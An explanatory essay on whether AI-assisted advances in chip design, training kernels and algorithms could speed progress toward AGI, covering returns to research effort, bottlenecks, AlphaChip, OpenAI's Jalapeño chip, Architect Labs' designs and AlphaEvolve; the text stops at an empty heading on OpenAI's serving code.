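# Whether advances in chips, data, architecture search and other areas of AI could speed progress toward AGI and superintelligence

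## What AI progress is made of, and how one part can speed up another

Artificial intelligence improves when developers train larger models or find better ways of training them. The most capable general systems today are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and other data. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write programs and carry out tasks. The leading companies hope these systems will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that people can do. Some also aim for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

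Building such systems takes chips, fast code to run on the chips, network designs and training data. Each is an adjacent area of general AI, meaning a part of AI or computing whose advances become an input to general systems. AI now helps with work in all of them. If better AI leads to better chips, which in turn lead to better AI, then AGI and superintelligence could arrive sooner than past trends would suggest. Whether that happens depends on how large the gains are, how long the delays between them are, and what else has to improve at the same time.

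### The inputs and how they multiply

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI models, run them, or test research ideas, is the input that outsiders can measure most easily. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers have used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. Spending accounts for most of the growth. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly fivefold growth.

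Researchers call algorithms and data, taken together, software. An algorithm here is a method, such as the structure of the network or the rule for adjusting it during training. Better data means cleaner text, a better mixture of sources, or examples that a model generated to train on. Anson Ho explains in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that researchers measure progress in both by how much less training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches last year's level with a quarter of the compute, software efficiency has risen fourfold.

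Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. A developer with ten units of compute and a fourfold efficiency gain can train a model as good as one that would have needed forty units with the old methods. Ho's best guess is that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Combined with fivefold annual growth in physical compute, that would make effective compute grow about fiftyfold a year, with a range of 10 to 250 across the interval.

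The multiplication is a simplification, because some of what looks like software progress comes from compute growth and might slow if compute stopped growing. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations one at a time in small models and surveyed the literature for the rest, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the missing efficiency appears only at large scale. In one comparison, a modern Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations, and 26 times at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

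Research labour contributes indirectly, through the better algorithms and data that people (and now AI systems) produce. They also need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for the final training of its models and the other 90% for experiments. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year. Because all the inputs have been rising together, it is hard to tell from the record how much each one contributed.

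### From Good's argument to the present one

The best-known account of self-reinforcing progress is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces Good's mechanism to a 1959 text and quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

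Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out an unstated step in Good's argument, which is that the process has to repeat. The first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each must be a better designer than the one before. Even then, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the machines could keep improving but more and more slowly. Good's premises therefore support the claim that the machines could design better ones, but not that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

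The present form of the argument requires only that AI help with some part of AI development, not that someone first build an ultraintelligent machine. Ord lists several ways it could help, including better chip designs, new tools for making chips, more efficient training, and changes to the software that surrounds a model. Each of these can form a feedback loop, in which better AI improves an input to AI development, which yields better AI again. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues generalize this idea with an economic model of a network of sectors, where research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in the others.

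A more efficient chip lets a developer train a stronger model for the same money, which is ordinary technical progress. But the stronger model is also better at chip design, among other things, which creates a feedback loop in which it can help design even more efficient chips.

### A gain, a contribution and an acceleration

People often move from "AI improved AI" straight to "AI progress will accelerate". Between the two lie three quite different effects.

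A one-off gain raises efficiency once but leaves the pace of later progress unchanged. Suppose that the kernels in a training system (small, heavily used programs that carry out basic operations on an AI chip) reach 50% of the chip's maximum speed. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, their speed can then at most double. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, one doubling equals less than four months of progress; if it grows threefold a year, one doubling equals about seven and a half months. The next model arrives that much sooner or is correspondingly better.

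A steady contribution is easier to mistake for an acceleration because it can be very large. Across industries from agriculture to semiconductors, keeping up a constant rate of improvement has taken more and more research effort. The same seems to be true of AI. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, while research staff and experimental compute have roughly tripled too. If hiring stopped and AI systems supplied the whole yearly tripling of effort, AI would come to do nearly all of the research, but progress would continue at the same rate as before.

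In an accelerating loop, the growth rate itself rises without outside help. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI capabilities speed up even though human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. Holding these inputs fixed matters because progress can also speed up when companies spend more. Acceleration driven by software gains alone, with chips and human staff held fixed, is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

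*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the Oxford research institute Forethought, uses a toy economy to show that a feedback loop doesn't always make growth accelerate. The economy has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 1%. Later, its inputs have doubled to 400. If output has also doubled, to 40, reinvestment adds 4 units and growth is still 1%. If output has quadrupled, to 80, reinvestment adds 8 units and growth rises to 2%. Human population growth accelerated like this for a long time. By Forethought's figures, the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years.

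A few successful rounds of improvement don't show which kind of loop is running. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves, warns that gains over a limited number of generations need not imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next. Any acceleration also ends eventually, because every technology runs into physical limits.

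### The returns to research effort

Whether the loop fades or accelerates depends on r, the returns to research effort. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency doubles, r is 1; if it quadruples, r is 2, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Todd's test, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, is whether doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms when the number of chips is fixed.

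Simple arithmetic shows why the threshold is 1. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice as many AI researchers always get twice as much done. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, but the next doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much work as the last. The next doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2 times as long, which is faster than the last only if r is greater than 1.

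With r = 1.5, the next doubling needs about 1.59 times as much work as the last, so a workforce twice the size finishes it in 79% of the time. With r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much work, so the doubled workforce takes 135% as long. With r = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes the same time.

These percentages compound, so their effect is larger than it first appears. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes 4.5 months as a recent doubling time for software efficiency in training. The three cases below start from that figure.

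| Time for each doubling, in months | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.6 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Third | 2.8 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Fifth | 1.8 | 4.5 | 14.8 |
| Tenth | 0.6 | 4.5 | 65 |
| All ten (about a 1,000-fold gain) | 20 | 45 | 241 |

A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes under two years in the first case and about twenty in the last. All three cases start with the same AI, which can already do all the research, and differ only in how fast ideas get harder to find. That is why so much of the debate is about the value of r, which published estimates put both above and below 1.

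The standard growth model behind the example, which economists use for innovation generally, reads

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where A is software efficiency and E is research effort. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. The exponent λ measures how well research divides among many workers: at λ = 1 there is no penalty for parallel work, and below 1 people duplicate each other's efforts or wait for each other. In this model r = λ/β. Full automation makes E proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ−β</sup>. Setting λ = 1 gives the percentages above.

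So r fixes the direction of the change, while the gap between λ and β fixes its speed. With r still at 1.5 but λ at 0.5, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last instead of 79%. The "no penalty" assumption is generous. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work, includes a July 2026 report in which Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining the work of millions of virtual researchers could cap progress even after full automation. (Ord also writes r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 there too, and the other values differ.)

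When r is above 1, the equation makes efficiency infinite within a finite time. In the first column of the table, the doublings add up to about 22 months however many there are, so efficiency would become infinite before the end of the second year. Nobody expects this to happen, and Ord traces the result to the assumption that feedback is instantaneous. A real loop takes time, which Ord calls its generation time, because someone has to develop the improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, efficiency can still grow faster than exponentially but cannot become infinite within a finite time.

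### When the other inputs stay fixed

The example also assumed that research needs only researchers. In practice, speeding up one input helps less and less while the others stay the same.

Suppose that a new model takes twelve months to develop, with six spent writing and fixing code and six spent waiting for experiments and training runs. AI that makes the coding ten times faster cuts the total to 6.6 months, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Another tenfold improvement in coding cuts it only to 6.06 months, and even infinitely fast coding would only double the overall pace. Cunningham and colleagues describe the same pattern for algorithms that depend on each other. If AI improves only one of two necessary processes, overall progress has a "growth spurt" and then stalls, unless AI begins to speed up the other process too.

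How much this limits progress depends on how easily one input can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If extra researchers can replace large experiments, by thinking harder or by learning more from small ones, then a bigger AI workforce can make much more progress with a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, most of the new researchers end up waiting for compute. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this elasticity from company data was inconclusive.

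Similarly, a chain of effects can weaken at each link. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%, and Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a loop has three links and each passes on 0.8% for every 1% it receives, the whole loop returns about 0.5% for an initial 1%. A long route, such as from better AI through chip design and manufacturing to the next training run, has more places to lose strength than a short one. However, an advance that relieves the scarcest input can matter more than its size suggests, because it makes the plentiful inputs useful again.

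Progress can also be lost at the last link. AI might become extremely good at tuning its own training code, where tests quickly and clearly show whether a change worked, without improving as much at work that is hard to check. AGI depends on broad capabilities, the kind that matter to the wider economy, and Cunningham and colleagues find that narrow capabilities, which feed back into algorithms, could accelerate without them.

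Three questions therefore apply to any advance in an adjacent area. The first is how large the gain is compared with the field's already very fast progress. A 10% saving in training compute equals about two weeks of software progress if the rate is tenfold a year, and about a month if it is threefold. The second is how long the gain takes to reach the next AI system. Developers can use a software improvement almost at once, as Chan and colleagues note, but a training run can last three months or more, and new hardware requires years of manufacturing and construction. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build. The third is what limits the gain, which could be a natural ceiling, a scarce input elsewhere in the chain, or a failure to carry over from the narrow task to general ability.

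## AI that designs the chips AI runs on

Designing chips is the slowest way AI could speed up its own development, because a chip must be manufactured before it can run a model. It is also the most literal example of a feedback loop, because OpenAI's models now help design chips that will run later OpenAI models. How much time this saves depends on which stages of the work the models speed up and how long the remaining stages take.

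### The stages of making a chip

Engineers start designing an AI chip by choosing its architecture, which includes how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory, and how data will move between them. They then write the chip's logic in a hardware description language. This code, called RTL (register-transfer level), specifies what each circuit does on every tick of the chip's clock. As the code is written, verification engineers use simulations and mathematical proofs to check that the logic does what the architects intended. Software tools then turn the code into a network of logic gates, and physical layout sets where each gate and wire goes on the silicon. The finished design then goes to the factory, a step called tape-out. After fabrication, the maker packages the chip with its memory, tests it and installs it in data centres.

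A bug found in simulation may take an engineer an afternoon to fix, but one found after tape-out can mean a new version of the chip and months of delay. Such bugs are common. In a paper translated in 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), a Chinese news report, the start-up Architect Labs says that first silicon works in 14% of chip projects, the lowest share in almost two decades. Three-quarters of projects run late. Meanwhile, vendors of chip-design software report productivity gains of up to tenfold from AI. Architect Labs concludes that AI has sped up single tasks without yet clearly improving whole projects.

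AI can already take a simple chip design from a written specification to a layout file. Kundu, in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, describes an agent from the start-up Verkor that did this for a processor core in 12 hours. Larger systems have been harder. In the experiment behind *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (December 2025), an AI system drew up a specification, then wrote, tested and corrected the components one by one. The components did well, but tests of the assembled system always revealed critical failures, which a person and the AI then had to debug together. Models have improved a good deal since then, but people still make the final decision. In *What the Architect Owns* (2026), a textbook chapter on AI in computer architecture, the human architect keeps the authority to reject a design and is responsible for the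 decision to deploy it.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

The best-known early attempt dealt with layout. A block of a chip contains macros, which are large components such as memory units, and many small logic cells. Their positions matter because long wires slow signals down and waste power. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google treated placement as a game. Each move places one macro on a grid. Once all the macros are placed, a conventional algorithm fills in the small cells, and the program receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, then makes the moves that led to good scores more likely. The program trained on older chip blocks first so that it could apply that experience to new ones.

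Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that the method, which Google later named AlphaChip, produced chip layouts in under six hours, compared with months for human experts. They said the layouts matched or beat the experts' layouts on power, performance and area. Google used the method for its own AI chips, the TPUs.

Other researchers could not reproduce the advantage. Google had released only part of its code and none of its TPU designs, so Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego rebuilt the missing pieces and in 2023 tested the method on public designs. A commercial tool and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and accepts harmful ones less often over time, generally did as well or better. The team also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial tool, which the *Nature* paper had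 not made clear. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued separately that Google had compared its method with weak alternatives.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied in November 2024 in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that the San Diego team had not first trained the method on older blocks, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested on outdated kinds of chip. The first objection is serious because learning from earlier chips was the method's main selling point. But the San Diego team could not have trained it on Google's blocks, which Google keeps private.

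*Nature* added an editor's note to the paper in 2023 while it looked into the complaints. The journal let the paper stand and published an addendum by its authors in September 2024. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design start-up, Ricursive Intelligence. Sequoia, one of its investors, says in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* that AlphaChip shaped four generations of TPU. It is therefore fairly clear that Google used the method. It remains unsettled whether the method beats the best alternatives on such chips, because nobody outside Google can run the comparison on TPU designs.

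The dispute over AlphaChip matters less for AI progress as a whole than its intensity suggests. In 2024 Google reported that, in each of three TPU generations, the blocks AlphaChip laid out used on average roughly 3 to 6% less wire than human experts' layouts. This saving is useful but small compared with the yearly improvement in AI chips.

### Jalapeño

Language models can work on earlier stages too, because RTL is code. The most important case so far is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI (2026) announced in June with Broadcom, which develops custom chips for other firms. OpenAI said the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of this kind. It credited its own models with speeding up parts of the design.

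The nine months leave out some of the work. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the team's first hires in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's write-up of OpenAI's conference talk, reports that OpenAI counted the nine months from the first RTL, although the architectural concept dates from late 2024.

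The time saved depends on the starting point. A chip of this type normally takes 1.5 to 2 years to design from scratch, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Nine months would cut that by half or more. Sixteen months would cut it by two to eight months, or 11 to 33%. The longer count is probably the fairer one to use, because the normal figure is for designs made from scratch.

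#### What the models contributed

OpenAI used its models on the chip's arithmetic circuits, among other things. It described this work in a November 2026 post, and 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a news report on the post, gives many of the figures. From early 2025 the engineers used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to propose changes to adders, multipliers and the circuits that convert between number formats. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that together the changes made the vector units (which process lists of numbers) about 13% smaller and the matrix units (which do most of a neural network's arithmetic) about 10% smaller. Shan and colleagues put the reduction for the vector units at 8%.

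These savings apply only to parts of the chip. If the two kinds of unit filled a third of it, shrinking them by 11% would free less than 4% of the total area. If all of that turned into performance per dollar, which has recently grown by about 49% a year, the gain would equal about five weeks of progress at that rate.

The models may have mattered more for the schedule. ServeTheHome reports that OpenAI's engineers made major changes until the day they froze the RTL, helped by a fast cycle of changing the design, measuring the result and checking it. A team that can change its chip that late can fit it to newer AI models.

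There are other good explanations for the speed. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom, which handled the physical implementation, reuses a lot of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. OpenAI credits close cooperation between hardware and software engineers as well as help from AI. Shan and colleagues think the timeline shows that AI accelerates chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and an exceptionally strong team with no older products to stay compatible with. Nobody built the same chip without AI, so we can't tell how many of the saved months are due to the models. I would not expect it to be most of them, since a model as old as GPT-4o did part of the work.

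凤凰网 reports that stronger models from OpenAI have since rewritten the RTL for key blocks of AMD's flagship AI chip, improving a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. AMD's engineers had already optimized these blocks heavily. OpenAI says the gain, achieved in under five months, equals about a year of normal progress. AMD has included some of the changes in a chip it recently sent for manufacture. However, the 14% is the best result on selected blocks, and the gains on AMD's next flagship general-purpose processor were below 10%.

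#### How good the chip is

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) reports tests of the Jalapeño chip on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis that measures how fast a system answers requests and how much work it gets through. On three openly available language models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300, and completed requests 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast. OpenAI calculated the work per watt from each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 for the Nvidia chips.

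Shan and colleagues watched some of the runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. The test requests were also simple, with one long prompt and one shorter answer rather than the many back-and-forth steps of an AI agent's work. And they think Jalapeño should be compared with Nvidia's newer Rubin rather than the GB200 and GB300. Rubin uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño and was already beginning to reach customers when Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. Jalapeño still produced more text per megawatt than Rubin did in its early public results, though about the same amount per dollar. Only Rubin's results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several words for the large one to check, so Jalapeño may have more room to improve.

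Little of this lead can come from smaller multipliers. OpenAI attributes it to designing the chip, memory, network and software together so that data travels less, and Jalapeño also has newer memory than the Nvidia chips in OpenAI's comparison. AI did speed up the work after fabrication. A new chip is of little use without efficient programs, and within two months OpenAI's engineers, working with its coding agent Codex, got three models they had not originally planned for running at high performance.

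Jalapeño is designed to run finished models (inference), not to train them, so OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia, as Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* points out. Jalapeño could still help OpenAI build its next model, though less directly. If it takes over the work of answering users, OpenAI can use more of its other chips for training. AI agents that do research also run on inference chips, and reinforcement learning uses inference to generate huge numbers of attempts. The scale is still small. OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts of Jalapeño systems, according to Shan and colleagues, who give a power figure of about 160 kilowatts for each group of 128 chips. That would be some 80,000 chips.

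### Redwood and Frostbite

People chose Jalapeño's architecture and wrote much of its logic. Architect Labs wants AI to do nearly all the design work below the specification, and in 2026 it presented two designs made this way.

Redwood is an AI accelerator for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. Two human architects wrote a high-level specification. 凤凰网 reports that the company's AI system produced the RTL, the tests and formal proofs, and the low-level software in under two weeks. The tests exercised more than 95% of each block's code and intended functions. When the architects changed the specification, a newly verified version was usually running on hardware within 48 hours.

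That hardware is an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Redwood runs on it at 250 megahertz, which is slow compared with finished chips, and handles small open language models. Architect Labs says Redwood has 1.75 times the throughput and 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small module for robots and similar devices. But Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that Redwood's figures are projected from the FPGA to a Samsung manufacturing process, while Nvidia's come from a finished chip. The analyst Jon Peddie likewise calls the project "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

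Running a design on an FPGA tests its logic. It shows whether the blocks work together and the software runs, which is where the system in the 2025 experiment failed. It doesn't show whether the final layout would reach its target speed, how much power a manufactured chip would draw or how many chips on a wafer would work. A data-centre chip is also a far larger project, with fast external memory and networks that connect thousands of chips.

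Architect Labs describes Redwood as an early step towards recursive self-improvement, because a Qwen model running on Redwood found ways to improve Redwood's circuit timing and kernels. This is self-improvement only in a narrow sense, because the AI system that created Redwood cannot have run on it, and a model small enough to fit on it is much weaker than the leading AI models.

Frostbite, the second design, goes further because AI agents also worked out the architecture. It is a general-purpose processor built around interaction nets, which represent a program as a graph and run it by rewriting pairs of connected nodes. According to Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), this could help because each rewrite affects only a small part of the graph, so the chip can do many at once, in any order, and get the same result. In one small example, placing five queens on a five-by-five board,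 the program needs 3,183 rewrites. Only 262 have to follow one another, so about twelve can run at each step on average. An ordinary processor uses area and power to rediscover such independent work while a program runs.

People decided what the chip should be good at by picking 25 test programs, and they let the agents tune the design on ten of them, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). Across all 25, Frostbite reached 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional core. Downing's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026) reports that it reached 3.83 times the performance per watt on the 15 programs that the agents had not tuned for. Most of the advantage carried over to new programs, which is good evidence against simple overfitting.

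The comparison is less demanding than it sounds. Downing identifies the conventional processor as an in-order core, which executes instructions in the order they are written, whereas the fastest processors rearrange them to avoid waiting. Architect Labs also ran some of the standard programs at a sixty-fourth of their usual size, which may favour a chip that keeps its data in small local memories. The results come from tests before manufacture. Frostbite exists as a complete layout file, but as with Redwood, no one has measured a finished chip. Even a successful chip would be a general-purpose processor, whereas most AI computation runs on accelerators. Frostbite is relevant mainly because AI agents found an unusual architecture and carried it through to layout.

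### How much time faster design saves

Suppose that designing a chip takes 18 to 24 months and getting from tape-out to the first working systems in a data centre takes another year. If AI halved the design time, the whole process would be about a third shorter, but even if design took no time, the process would still take a year.

A year from tape-out is about right for the first systems. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, and Shan and colleagues' account implies that the first chips reached the laboratory around May 2026, six months later. OpenAI's conference timeline has Codex running on the chip in early 2026, which would mean a shorter wait. OpenAI planned its first deployment for the end of 2026, 13 months after tape-out. Nvidia completed Rubin's tape-out in October 2025 and was starting to ship systems in August 2026, about ten months later.

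A year is too short to produce large numbers of chips. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño's production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output coming late in the year, about two years after tape-out. The table shows both cases.

| Normal design phase | Tape-out to use | Whole path | Path with design halved | Time saved | Time saved by instant design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 12 months | 30 months | 21 months | 30% | 60% |
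| 24 months | 12 months | 36 months | 24 months | 33% | 67% |
| 18 months | 24 months | 42 months | 33 months | 21% | 43% |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 36 months | 25% | 50% |

Companies can partly overcome this limit by working on several generations at once. OpenAI says its second chip is deep in development and its third is taking shape, although the first has only just left the laboratory. A company that needed nine months for each design could send a new one to the factory every nine months, so its hardware would improve more often, even if each chip took two years to arrive in large numbers.

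Overlap doesn't make the feedback faster, though. GPT-4o worked on Jalapeño's circuits in 2025, and most of the resulting chips will arrive in late 2027. They can't be much help to the models that design later chips until then. Meanwhile, on the software side, OpenAI has already replaced GPT-4o several times. Ord's generation time, the delay before an improvement begins to produce further improvements, is therefore more than two years for this loop.

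AI has done less so far to shorten the factory stages. Chipmakers use machine learning to spot defects in images of wafers, adjust machines and predict when those machines will fail. They also use it to prepare masks, the patterned plates through which light prints circuits onto silicon. Nvidia said in March 2024 that the manufacturer TSMC was putting Nvidia's mask-calculation software into production. The calculations ran about 45 to 60 times faster after being moved to Nvidia's chips, and generative AI could roughly double the speed again. But a wafer must still pass through hundreds of physical steps over several months, and faster calculations do little to shorten those steps.

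Faster design doesn't create more factory capacity either. Jalapeño and Rubin use the same generation of TSMC's manufacturing technology, so each wafer OpenAI buys for Jalapeño leaves roughly one fewer for Nvidia to use for Rubin. The benefit of a new design therefore depends on how it compares with the chip it displaces, and on which resource is scarce. By Shan and colleagues' figures, a Jalapeño compute die can do about 23% less arithmetic at peak than a Rubin die of similar size, which is a disadvantage if wafers are the main limit. But OpenAI's main limit at present is electrical power, and Jalapeño serves more text per megawatt.

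## AI that makes training and serving code faster

A new chip takes about a year to get from tape-out to a data centre, but a company can install a faster program within days on the chips it already owns. The programs that matter most here are kernels, which run on each chip, and schedulers, which assign jobs to machines.

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A chip's arithmetic units do this very quickly, but only if the numbers arrive in time from its memory, which is far slower. A matrix multiplication kernel cuts the matrices into tiles and uses each tile as often as it can before fetching the next. Tiles that are too small leave the arithmetic units idle, and tiles that are too big don't fit in the fast memory beside those units. The best size depends on the chip, the shape of the matrices and what the rest of the program is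 doing, so engineers can spend months on a single kernel.

Poor scheduling wastes capacity too. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if half of its processors are idle.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-documented AI system for this kind of work is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. An engineer gives it a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

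AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle. It takes one program from its database as the parent and puts it into a prompt with some earlier attempts and their scores. A language model responds with edits to the parent, each giving a passage of code to find and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator runs the result, often on quick tests first to reject bad candidates without using much compute. The new program goes into the database with its score. High scorers are more likely to become parents, but the database also keeps programs that differ from the high scorers, because a search that only refines its current best program can miss better designs.

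The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one that made many suggestions and a stronger one that occasionally made better ones. It needed thousands of suggestions per problem, while Google DeepMind's earlier system, FunSearch, needed millions. Novikov and colleagues switched off parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered. On a matrix multiplication problem, results got worse when every suggestion started from the original program, and also when a small model made all the suggestions. A better Gemini model therefore improves AlphaEvolve even if the rest of the system stays the same.

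### What it changed at Google

AlphaEvolve is best known for a mathematical result, a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49, but Google has also used it on its own computers. One task was to improve Borg, the scheduler for Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that ranks the machines with enough room for a job. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

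$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and a higher score is better. The two fractions add up to the least when *c* and *m* are equal, so machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly tend to come out on top.

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −3. A machine with 8 cores and 128 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, because the job would take half of its free cores but only an eighth of its free memory. Borg would choose the first machine and keep the second for a job that needs a lot of memory.

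Google tested the formula in a simulator, checked it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and then installed it everywhere. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. According to *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, the formula had already been in production for over a year.

The result most relevant to AI progress is a faster kernel for training Gemini. AlphaEvolve wrote new rules for choosing the kernel's tile size, and the evaluator timed them on real TPUs, using half of the matrix shapes that Google had collected from the kernel's users and keeping the other half for a final check. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the engineers' own rules, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. Changing the tile size doesn't change the underlying calculation, so AlphaEvolve could not have gained speed by skipping part of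 it.

The two percentages differ so much because this kernel accounts for only a small part of training time. Making it 1.23 times as fast cuts its running time by about 19%. If that shortened training by 1%, the kernel took up only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%.

Novikov and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve achieved a 32% speedup in one configuration of a kernel for attention, the operation a Transformer uses to relate the words of a text to each other. In an upcoming TPU, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit. However, the software that turns the circuit's design code into logic gates independently made the same simplification, so the change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

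### What a 1% saving is worth

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the bottom of the range that follows from Ho's estimate, a gain by a factor *g* is worth

$$365 \times \frac{\ln g}{\ln 10}\ \text{days}$$

of ordinary progress. A 1% cut in training time makes *g* equal to 1/0.99, which gives 1.6 days. So the new kernel was worth about a day and a half. With threefold growth it would have been worth a little over three days.

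Gemini helped speed up the training of later Gemini models, so this is a feedback loop, but a very weak one. A model trained with 1% more compute is barely better at finding the next speedup, and it has to look for it in code that someone has already optimized.

The time that engineers save could matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cut the work on the kernel from several months to days, although the announcement says from weeks to days. Engineers could then tune many kernels that would not have been worth months of their time.

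Google's later reports are broader but contain fewer numbers relevant to AI training. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool in TPU design. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast storage, a job that had taken people months. It also cut unnecessary writing to disk in Google's Spanner database by 20%. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

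Companies outside Google report much larger gains from AlphaEvolve. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models, and the chemistry software firm Schrödinger sped up the training and use of its models about fourfold. Google had almost certainly put more work into Gemini's code before using AlphaEvolve, so there was less left to improve.

### OpenAI's serving code

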